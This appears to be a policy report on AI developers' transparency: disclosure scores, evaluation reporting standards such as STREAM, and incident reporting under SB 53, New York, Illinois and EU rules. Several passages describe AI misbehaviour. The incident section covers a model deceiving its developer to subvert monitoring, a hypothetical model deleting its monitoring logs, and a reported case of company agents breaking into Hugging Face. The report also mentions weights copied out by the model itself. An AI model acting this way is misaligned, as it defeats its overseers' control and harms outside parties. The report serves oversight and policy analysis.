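### More about capabilities than about risks

Companies scored worst on subjects that the state disclosure laws mostly do not cover. They earned 15 percent of the available points on the properties of their training data, 25 percent on how people use their models, and 26 percent on computing power. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. A developer can therefore have a low total score without hiding its safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60 percent of the points on risks, well above their overall scores, while Google and Meta each earned 20 percent and xAI and Mistral earned none.

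The indicators on testing are closer to what the laws require. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or training on the answers.

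Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, while Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. Only three companies published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

Wan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to incentives. Good capability results help a company sell its product, but risk results may help somebody sue it. If that is right, competition will lead developers to keep publishing capability scores without any law, and a legal duty would add most by covering risk results. SB 53 already creates such a duty for large developers, but it does not require them to release code and prompts or to check their tests for overlap with the training data. Readers need such details to compare one developer's results with another's.

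IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers. IBM reported a total cost of $10 million for its model, and Writer, in second place, reported $7 million to $8 million. Those sums are far too small to pay for the 10^26 operations that the state laws use to define a frontier model. Both companies also sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying. The larger developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

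The *AI Transparency Atlas*, a study of model documentation from December 2025, points the same way. It found the largest deficits in safety-critical categories.

### Late and missing reports

A report that arrives weeks after the model is of little use to a customer deciding whether to adopt it on the first day. Several prominent developers were late in 2025:

- **Google** made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its first model card in mid-April, about three weeks later. It had labelled the March version "experimental".
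- **xAI** released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Its model card carries the date August 20, six weeks later.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- **Meta** published a model card for Llama 4, which included an estimate of the emissions from training, but no technical report.

These cases are not all equally serious. GPT-4.1 may well have posed little new risk, and OpenAI had already published system cards for more capable models. But in each case the developer decided for itself what counted as a release or which models deserved a report. SB 53 removes some of that discretion by requiring a report by the release date for any model that meets a computing threshold, however the developer describes it. If Grok 4 had come out a year later and met the threshold, a six-week delay in publishing its report would have violated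 the law.

### The voluntary schemes now running

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process is the most public of the current schemes. Since 2025 the OECD has hosted its reports, in which developers answer a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks. The shared questions make it easier to compare companies' policies. However, each report covers a company's practices as a whole, so a reader who wants a particular model's test results still needs the model report.

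American schemes rely more on private access. In May 2026 CAISI, the federal testing body, made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Officials may learn more this way than from a public report, since they can run their own tests.

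Following the president's order in June, the administration then drew up a broader framework for reviewing models before release, which leading developers discussed at the White House on August 4. Participation is voluntary, and Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details. The secret parts include which models the framework covers and the thresholds it uses, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration had still not released the framework in September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an unreviewed model was outside the framework's scope or its developer declined to take part.

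On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Companies would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give their oversight staff enough authority, and bring in outside evaluators. An independent committee of the board would review internal reports on these controls, but the reports would not go to the public.

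*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, criticizes the pact in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and that they use "will" once, when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. He considers the document less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

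Martin's deeper objection is economic. Staff and computing power used for safety can't be used to make a model more capable, and the accord gives companies no added reason to accept that trade-off. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues that self-regulation will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also presented it as the start of what the companies would do.

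The record of the 2023 commitments gives the sceptics some support. The commitments included protecting models' weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they were doing this. Yet eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index did disclose their security measures, which the researchers partly credit to their own requests. The two groups of companies are different, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that companies disclose more when someone who will publish the answer asks them a specific question than when they have only made a general promise.

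The newest scheme is the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with developers in Scotland. Signatories to its ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026).

### Whether SB 53 has improved publication

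Every model in the index came out before SB 53 took effect, so the index cannot yet show whether the law has increased disclosure. Individual allegations that a developer has breached the law do not show this either, because they do not establish how often other developers comply or what the accused developer would have published without the law.

Researchers could usefully compare every flagship release by the same developers in 2025 and 2026. For each, they would record how many days after release the report appeared, whether it gave the results of risk assessments, and whether it described the role of outside evaluators. They should also note details that the law does not require, because a developer might publish on time but cut its report from eighty pages to the ten that its lawyers consider sufficient.

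Even a large improvement would not prove that the law caused it. Suppose, hypothetically, that large frontier developers published risk results on release day for five of ten models in 2025 and nine of ten in 2026. If companies not covered by the law improved from four in ten to eight in ten over the same period, the more likely explanation is something that affected everyone, such as public alarm about AI hacking. Researchers could also compare topics within the same reports. SB 53 requires developers to disclose risk results but not energy use, so if they disclosed more about both to the same degree, the law probably caused little of the improvement.

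Releases between January and August 2026 are the most informative, because California could already penalise a missing report and the EU could not until August. The sample would be small, since few developers release flagship models, and some companies may have changed their disclosure practices as soon as Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Still, the comparison requires no confidential information, because release dates and most model reports are public.

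## What an evaluation report needs before results can be compared

Readers can compare two developers' test results only if both reports explain how the developers ran their tests. Suppose the developer of an invented model, Alder, reports that it completed 31 of 50 exercises in breaking into computer networks, and a rival reports 38 of 50 for a model called Birch. Birch may be more dangerous, or it may have had ten attempts at each exercise while Alder had one, or the rival may have written easier exercises or marked them more generously.

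### What the laws leave open

SB 53 does not require that explanation. In the act's findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient. But the section on transparency reports sets no standard form for the risk assessment summaries that large developers must publish. The act does not mention the number of questions in a test, the tools and attempts the model had, the grading method or the margin of error. It encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures but explicitly does not require them to. The New York and Illinois laws also require only a summary.

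Alder's developer could probably comply with a few sentences saying that it tested the model for cyber risk, that the model completed 31 of 50 exercises, that an outside firm repeated some runs, and that the risk was acceptable.

SB 53 could improve reports indirectly. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If Alder's developer promised in its framework to follow a particular reporting standard, it could be fined for breaking that promise. However, the act does not require it to choose a reporting standard.

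In Europe, the AI Office should receive enough information to make some comparisons, because signatories to the Code of Practice must send it their methods and sample transcripts along with their results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) notes that the Code also requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the score should reflect the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, the result should hold outside the test, and someone else should be able to get the same result.

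### STREAM, category by category

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues revised the standard after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. For each criterion, a report gets half a point if it meets a stated minimum and a full point if it also gives the further details listed. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in another paper.

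The first category is **threat relevance**. The developer should say what capability the test measures, who might misuse it and how, and what score would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks it. It should also say whether it chose that score before running the test, and include a sample question. Without this, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 60 percent is alarming or reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, since the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence of danger, so the model would need more testing.

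A reader also needs to know which threats the developer did not test. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a side-by-side comparison of eight developers, notes that Anthropic focused on biological risks when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations for chemical ones. A reader who didn't know this could mistake the absence of reported chemical risks for a good result.

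Under **test construction and grading**, the report should give the number of questions, the form of the answers, and who wrote the answer key. If people marked the answers, the report should state their qualifications and how closely they agreed. If an AI model marked them, the report should name the model and say whether anybody compared its marks with a human's. Faults in construction or grading can raise or lower a score. A model may guess the right multiple-choice answers from quirks in the wording, while a rigid marking scheme may reject a correct answer because it uses different units. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and mark them more favourably.

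**Elicitation**, the help a model gets during testing, probably causes the most trouble for comparisons, because the same model can perform very differently with different help. The report should identify the version tested, the safeguards in place, and the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time allowed. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. A model with a 30 percent chance of completing an exercise on each independent attempt has a 97 percent chance of completing it at least once in ten. If Birch was allowed more attempts than Alder, it could score higher even if it is no better, or is worse.

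A report needs to state whether safeguards were on during testing, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, clearly stated that it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between April 2 and April 9, 2026, with the biological content filter off. Turning safeguards off does not always raise a score, though. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two tests with its safeguards in place, perhaps because the retraining that removes refusals also weakens the model a little.

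A developer should usually report a model's average and highest performance scores, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. An average can hide the one run in which a model gives a dangerously good answer. The developer should also show how results changed when it varied important conditions, or say that it did not vary them. In an invented example from the standard, a model averages 47.3 percent with the ordinary setup and 63.7 percent with better supporting software, a larger computing budget and the best of five answers. Publishing only the lower figure would give a misleading impression of the risk, even though the figure is accurate.

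**Baselines** give readers something to compare a score with, ideally the performance of human experts. The report should say how many people took the test, what they were expert in, how much time they had and what they could look up. "Above human average" means little if the people tested were tired or rushed, and a weak human score can make a model look more dangerous than it is. When a human comparison is impractical, the developer should explain why and offer another, such as a comparison with a more capable model. Comparisons with other models can be falsely reassuring, because a series of small improvements can take models past a worrying level without any one of them looking like a big step.

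The final category, **interpretation**, covers how the developer got from scores to a decision. The developer should state which results mattered most, whether anyone disagreed, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. A developer that omits the last of these can explain away almost any score. It should also predict how far the model might improve over the next few months as users find better ways to use it.

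### What three reports left out

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its three authors had also helped write STREAM. Two analysts separately compared most of the tests with the criteria, although only one made the first assessment of Gemini's. All three authors then discussed every judgement and settled the few disagreements that remained by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

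The study counts 23 criteria rather than 28 because some are alternatives. For instance, a test has either human or automated graders, so a developer never has to describe both. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 overstates how well any one developer reported, because it combines the best parts of three documents. The best-documented test in the o3 report partly or fully met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19. The developers also left out different details, even when they reported similar tests. All three reported a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a SecureBio benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory work. Google labelled its confidence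 intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores without the intervals.

Some other gaps would also be easy to fill, because the missing fact is in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The seven criteria that no developer met may be harder to meet. None of the developers published a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or said exactly what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may fear helping attackers, giving away commercially valuable methods, or letting test questions leak into training data. But a single question with the pathogen's name blacked out would reveal very little, and OpenAI had published one like that in 2024.

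Anthropic came fairly close to avoiding the last of those omissions by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how it would combine the results. If a model passed the threshold on two of five tests, a reader would not know whether Anthropic would still consider it safe enough.

The study is limited to three reports on one kind of risk, and it judges them by a standard that the same researchers wrote. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the companies had no chance to follow it. The study chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time and left out companies that had published too little to assess, so a typical report from spring 2025 was probably worse.

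Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but nobody appears to have published a STREAM assessment of 2026 reports that would test this. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July. The highest grade for risk assessment was a C+, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. But the index also judges how well companies test their models. For example, the institute praised Anthropic for "strong elicitation". A company could therefore improve its grade by running better tests and still not tell readers how it ran them.

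### How the setup changes the score

The Virology Capabilities Test shows that a comparison between models can depend on the answer format. When OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer from a list, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested that the newer model was no better at solving laboratory problems. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer, and o1 scored 35 percent while o3 scored 44 percent.

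The correct answer is much harder to guess in the recommended format, where any combination of the five options could be correct. A random guess is right only about one time in 31, compared with one time in five when there is a single correct option. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may be saturated, meaning that a better model can no longer score noticeably higher on it. The format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

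OpenAI disclosed which format it had used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader who knew the two scores and not the formats could compare o1's 59 percent in the easy format with o3's 44 percent in the hard one and wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

Reed and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to improve Google's report. They added human expert scores to its six chemical and biological results and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. These scores make most of the results easier to understand. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken a harder version than Gemini, as the researchers say in a note, so the comparison makes the model look better than it should.

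A small number of questions causes a different problem. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of knowledge about biological weapons with only 33 questions. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of them correctly, or about 20. The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.17,

or 17 percentage points either side. On a large set of similar questions, the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 77 percent. If the developer considers 70 percent dangerous, this test cannot show which side of the line the model is on. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 questions.

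Running the same 33 questions a hundred times would show precisely how the model does on those questions, but not how it would do on different ones. A report therefore has to specify what its interval describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

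A score can also depend on the setup around the model. Suppose Alder scores 70 percent on a reasoning test with the standard setup and 100 percent with a setup its developer adapted to suit it, while Birch scores 79 percent with the standard setup. Birch leads by nine points when both models use the standard setup, but someone who compared Alder's 100 with Birch's 79 would put Alder well ahead.

That does not make the 100 percent wrong or unfair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, advised in July 2026 that evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way. According to the guidance, whether they should also prompt the models in the same way depends on what they want to find out. Using the same prompts is best for comparing models' performance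 under fixed conditions, but a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about the most it can do.

For catastrophic risk, that maximum usually matters more, because a determined attacker will not stick to the standard setup. But a regulator deciding which of two models to examine first also needs a fair comparison. The simplest solution is to publish both scores and explain how the setups differed. The network also recommends that evaluators who keep adjusting a test should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. Too much tuning can also mislead, because a setup fitted closely to one set of questions may produce a score that the model cannot match on others.

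### Missing settings in a hundred thousand results

Reed and colleagues read three documents closely, while *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The system, released in June 2026, gathers these results from leaderboards, testing software and other public sources and displays them in a common format. To decide what the format should contain, the team reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

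Each card traces a score to the exact test behind it. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, turns out to refer to the advanced section of a particular version called MATH-500. The card then answers four questions for the reader:

- Does the record give enough settings for somebody else to rerun the test?
- How complete is the documentation?
- Did the developer or somebody else report the score?
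- Do scores differ between setups or between organisations?

For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Usually it omits both the limit on the length of the model's answer and the "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary. In tests of agents, the records never include the plan for the evaluation or the limits on it, which makes exercises like Alder's harder to compare.

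Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than independent evaluators did. In 180 cases where both had reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the independent evaluators' records contained an average of only 16.6 percent of them.

Most scores also can't be checked against another party's results, because 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. The system found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same scoring method, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5 percent threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the threshold ignores the number of questions. On a 33-question test, two more or fewer correct answers change the score by six points.

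These figures describe AI testing in general better than frontier safety reports, because the collection includes thousands of models that no disclosure law covers. A setting can also be missing because the system failed to collect it from where the developer published it. The 96.5 percent is best read as the share of results that a reader could not reproduce from these public records. That is a serious problem, but it does not prove that developers kept the settings secret.

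### What government institutes recommend

Government guidance now covers much of the same material, but none of it is binding. NIST published a draft on running and reporting automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft comes from CAISI, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The international network based its own document partly on this draft.

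Canada's contribution is the shortest and probably the most useful to a lawmaker. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It proposes that every evaluator, including a developer testing its own model, should at least state:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- what it measures and how;
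- which model or system the evaluator tested, with its settings;
- the limits of the results, including their statistical uncertainty;
- any conflicts of interest.

The last item is not among STREAM's 28 criteria, although STREAM requires reports to disclose some affiliations. The Canadian guidance also explains why the type of use matters. One test may represent an ordinary user who asks a question once, and another a user who rephrases it hundreds of times until the model complies. The same model could look safe in the first test and dangerous in the second, and both results would be correct.

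ISED wants nearly all evaluations to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent. A second model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. ISED would let evaluators withhold test questions and attack methods from the public and share them with trusted bodies instead.

Most of this guidance fits question-and-answer tests best. The network's document excludes agents, attempts to break safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with the tools they already have. Version 1 of STREAM also leaves out uplift studies and red-teaming. These omissions matter because such tests can reflect real danger more closely than question-and-answer tests do. NIST is working on part of the problem and will take comments on a draft about uplift until February 22,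 2027.

### Can a complete form hide a poor test?

A developer could fill in every field and still have run a useless test. It might describe in detail a test made of outdated, easy questions, then conclude that its model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can comply with STREAM even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", and they say nobody should use the standard on its own to judge whether a model is safe. Reuel and colleagues accept a similar limit, since their completeness score measures whether documentation exists, not whether the test was rigorous. ISED adds that very rigid reporting formats may encourage developers to game them.

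Outsiders can criticise a poor test only if they know how it worked. Reed and colleagues could explain the tie between o1 and o3 because OpenAI had disclosed the answer format. If OpenAI had published only "59 percent", the score would have looked just as authoritative, but outsiders could not have seen the problem. Requiring developers to publish a sample question also gives them a reason to avoid embarrassingly easy questions.

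This reply is convincing for individual tests, but only if somebody competent reads the report. It also does little about missing tests. A developer could run eight tests, fully describe the five with reassuring results, and leave out the other three. STREAM tries to limit this by requiring developers to mention other important evidence and to say whether they registered their plans in advance with a credible outside party. But a developer willing to hide a bad result could leave it out there too, and readers couldn't detect the omission from the form alone.

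It is also uncertain whether readers would make good use of all this detail. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite its similar name, calls for studies of whether people can find the testing conditions in a report and recognise unsupported claims, and of how much work the reports take. The results would help lawmakers decide how long a legal form should be. For now, there is a better case for requiring a short list of facts than for writing all 28 STREAM criteria into law.

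### A minimum list of fields

Eleven fields, based mainly on STREAM and the Canadian guidance, would prevent most of the confusion described above. SB 53 does not specifically require most of them. The right-hand column gives invented entries for Alder.

| Field | What to state | Invented entry for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The capability and threat that the test represents | Whether the model could help a small criminal group break into a company's network |
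| Model tested | The version, and how it differs from the released one | The released version |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and any attempts to get around them | Refusals of hacking requests switched off |
| Test contents | Number, type and source of tasks, with an example | 50 exercises written by staff, one printed in full |
| Grading | Who or what judged success, and any check on the grader | A program checked whether the model had retrieved a hidden file; staff reviewed ten cases |
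| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, attempts, and limits on time or computing | One attempt per exercise, four hours, ordinary security tools; prompts in an appendix |
| Result | Score, number of runs and uncertainty | 31 of 50, or 62 percent, in one run; 95 percent interval of 48 to 74 percent |
| Comparison | Human or model scores, and any difference in conditions | The previous model completed 19 with the same setup; no human baseline because of cost |
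| Changes to the method | Departures from a published method, with both scores if available | None, because the developer wrote the test |
| Decision rule | The score that would have changed the conclusion, and when the developer set it | 40 or more, set two months before testing |
| Evaluators and omissions | Who ran the test, their ties to the developer, and what the report withholds | Staff ran it; a paid outside firm repeated 12 exercises and has seen the 49 unpublished ones |

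## What incident reporting laws require

The three state laws require an incident report for only four kinds of event, three of which involve actual harm. The European rules cover more events, require much more detail and set deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

### California's four kinds of incident

The California Legislature counts any of the following as a *critical safety incident*:

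- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changing or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

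Most thefts of weights would fall outside this definition. If a spy copied the weights of the invented model Alder and stored them for later, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, because it had injured nobody. The value of the weights would probably make no difference, even if it exceeded $1 billion. A loss counts as catastrophic only if the model itself does something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading control, and here a person stole the weights.

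A minor injury to one person is enough to make stolen weights or loss of control reportable, because the wording requires only "bodily injury", not serious injury. Financial damage can make an incident reportable only if it results from a catastrophic risk and exceeds $1 billion.

The act does not define "loss of control", and in many cases the meaning of that term may determine whether an incident must be reported. If Alder told a patient to take the wrong dose of a medicine, that would be a dangerous mistake but not obviously a loss of control. The developer could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the incident, however ill the patient became.

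Only the deception category applies before anyone suffers harm, and it is limited. Suppose Alder deletes entries from the logs that its developer uses to monitor it. The developer need not report this if it happens in a test of whether Alder will tamper with logs. If it happens during ordinary work, or in a test of something else, the developer must decide whether it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the act provides no way to measure the increase. The deception must also be "against the frontier developer", so deceiving a customer or breaking into another company's computers does not qualify. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover that summer's OpenAI hack, in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

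The part of SB 53 that protects whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition. A theft of weights also counts if it damages property, and the model does not have to be a frontier model. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not add to what a developer must report.

### What counts elsewhere

The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted California's four categories almost word for word. An event that qualifies in California therefore also qualifies in New York and Illinois, as long as their laws cover the model.

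The EU defines a *serious incident* by the harm that follows rather than by how the model behaved. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists the harms the AI Act covers as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. One death is enough, and there is no minimum sum for property damage. Under the Code of Practice, whose text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, harm to health includes mental health, and a developer must report even if its model led to the harm only indirectly. A wrong dose that seriously harmed a patient would probably qualify.

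The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether a person takes them or the model copies itself out. The Act's list of harms does not mention cybersecurity, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict, so a developer could argue that a breach with no further consequences is not a serious incident. That argument would be risky for a signatory, because the Code sets a separate deadline for such breaches. It is weaker still for Alder's payroll break-in, because copying employees' records probably also infringes data protection law, which exists to protect a fundamental right.

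The state laws are broader in one respect. If Alder deceived its developer without causing any harm or breach, the developer might have to report this in all three states but not in Europe. The Code would treat the deception as a *near miss*, meaning that a serious incident could have happened but did not. A European report includes near misses only if they are part of a pattern that the developer can reasonably connect to a serious incident.

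The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on that duty in September 2025 but did not cover the duty for general-purpose models. Some companies will have both duties, and the law firm Latham & Watkins advises them to align their reporting processes where possible.

### Deadlines and what starts the clock

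California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The act does not specify whether a strong suspicion counts as discovery, so a developer could argue that the 15 days begin only when its investigation ends.

The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The section does not specify which moment governs if they are days apart. The earlier one is the more sensible reading, because otherwise a developer could extend its deadline by putting off its conclusion. Illinois also allows 72 hours but avoids this problem by using reasonable belief alone.

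*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a lawyers' alert from April, describes the 72-hour rule as one of several marked differences from California's law. It also says Governor Hochul signed the act on March 27, 2026, the same date the Machine Herald gave.

All three states require a developer to give a warning within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, and need not go to the office that collects incident reports. In California and New York the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, but neither text makes clear whether the warning replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would send both.

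The EU Code sets four deadlines:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- **10 days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonably likely link between the model and the harm is enough, even without proof that the model caused it. Developers have twice as long to report a death as to report stolen weights, possibly because a failing power grid or a stolen model can go on causing damage while officials wait to hear about it.

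Only companies that follow the Code have to meet these deadlines. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. Meta, which has not signed the Code, must still report serious incidents but could defend a different timetable.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives developers little reason to look for incidents. The Code partly corrects this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell customers and users how to report problems. The state laws contain no comparable list, though a large developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

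### What the report must contain

California's reporting form has to cover four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

New York and Illinois require the same four items on their forms. None of the states asks for the cause, the model's instructions, the number of people affected or what the developer has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

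Seven of the nine items on the European list belong in the initial report: the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, a description of the available material on the model's role in the incident, the developer's response, and anything the developer recommends that the authorities do. If the developer does not yet know something, it must record that.

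The developer can submit the remaining two items later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The other is any related pattern the developer has noticed since release, such as a series of near misses. The developer must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

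The European Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the form's fields follow the Code's list.

The extra detail would help officials learn by comparing incidents. Suppose three developers each report that a model entered a computer system without permission. A regulator that received only California's four items might learn just that three break-ins had occurred. If the reports also gave the causes, the regulator might see that all three models had used passwords left in shared folders, and could warn other companies.

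Longer reports also increase a developer's legal risk, because its account of a failed safeguard could become evidence against it. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to penalties, but adds that it "remains to be seen" whether the principle will hold in practice. SB 53 contains no such statement, but New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

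### Who can see the reports

In all three states, individual incident reports are exempt from public records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. California's legislators justified this by saying that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The incident rules do not prohibit a developer from publishing its own report.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Illinois has almost the same rule.

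New York gives its new office more freedom. The office may share reports with other government bodies, guided by factors such as the incident's severity and any continuing danger, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. It may, but need not, weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Reports it shares remain exempt from New York's public records law.

In Europe, the AI Office must handle reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and national authorities may hold the same documents.

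None of the four sets of incident rules requires the developer to notify the people an incident has harmed. In the payroll case, the supplier's employees might learn that Alder had copied their records only because a separate data breach law required someone to tell them.

### California's portal and its first yearly summary

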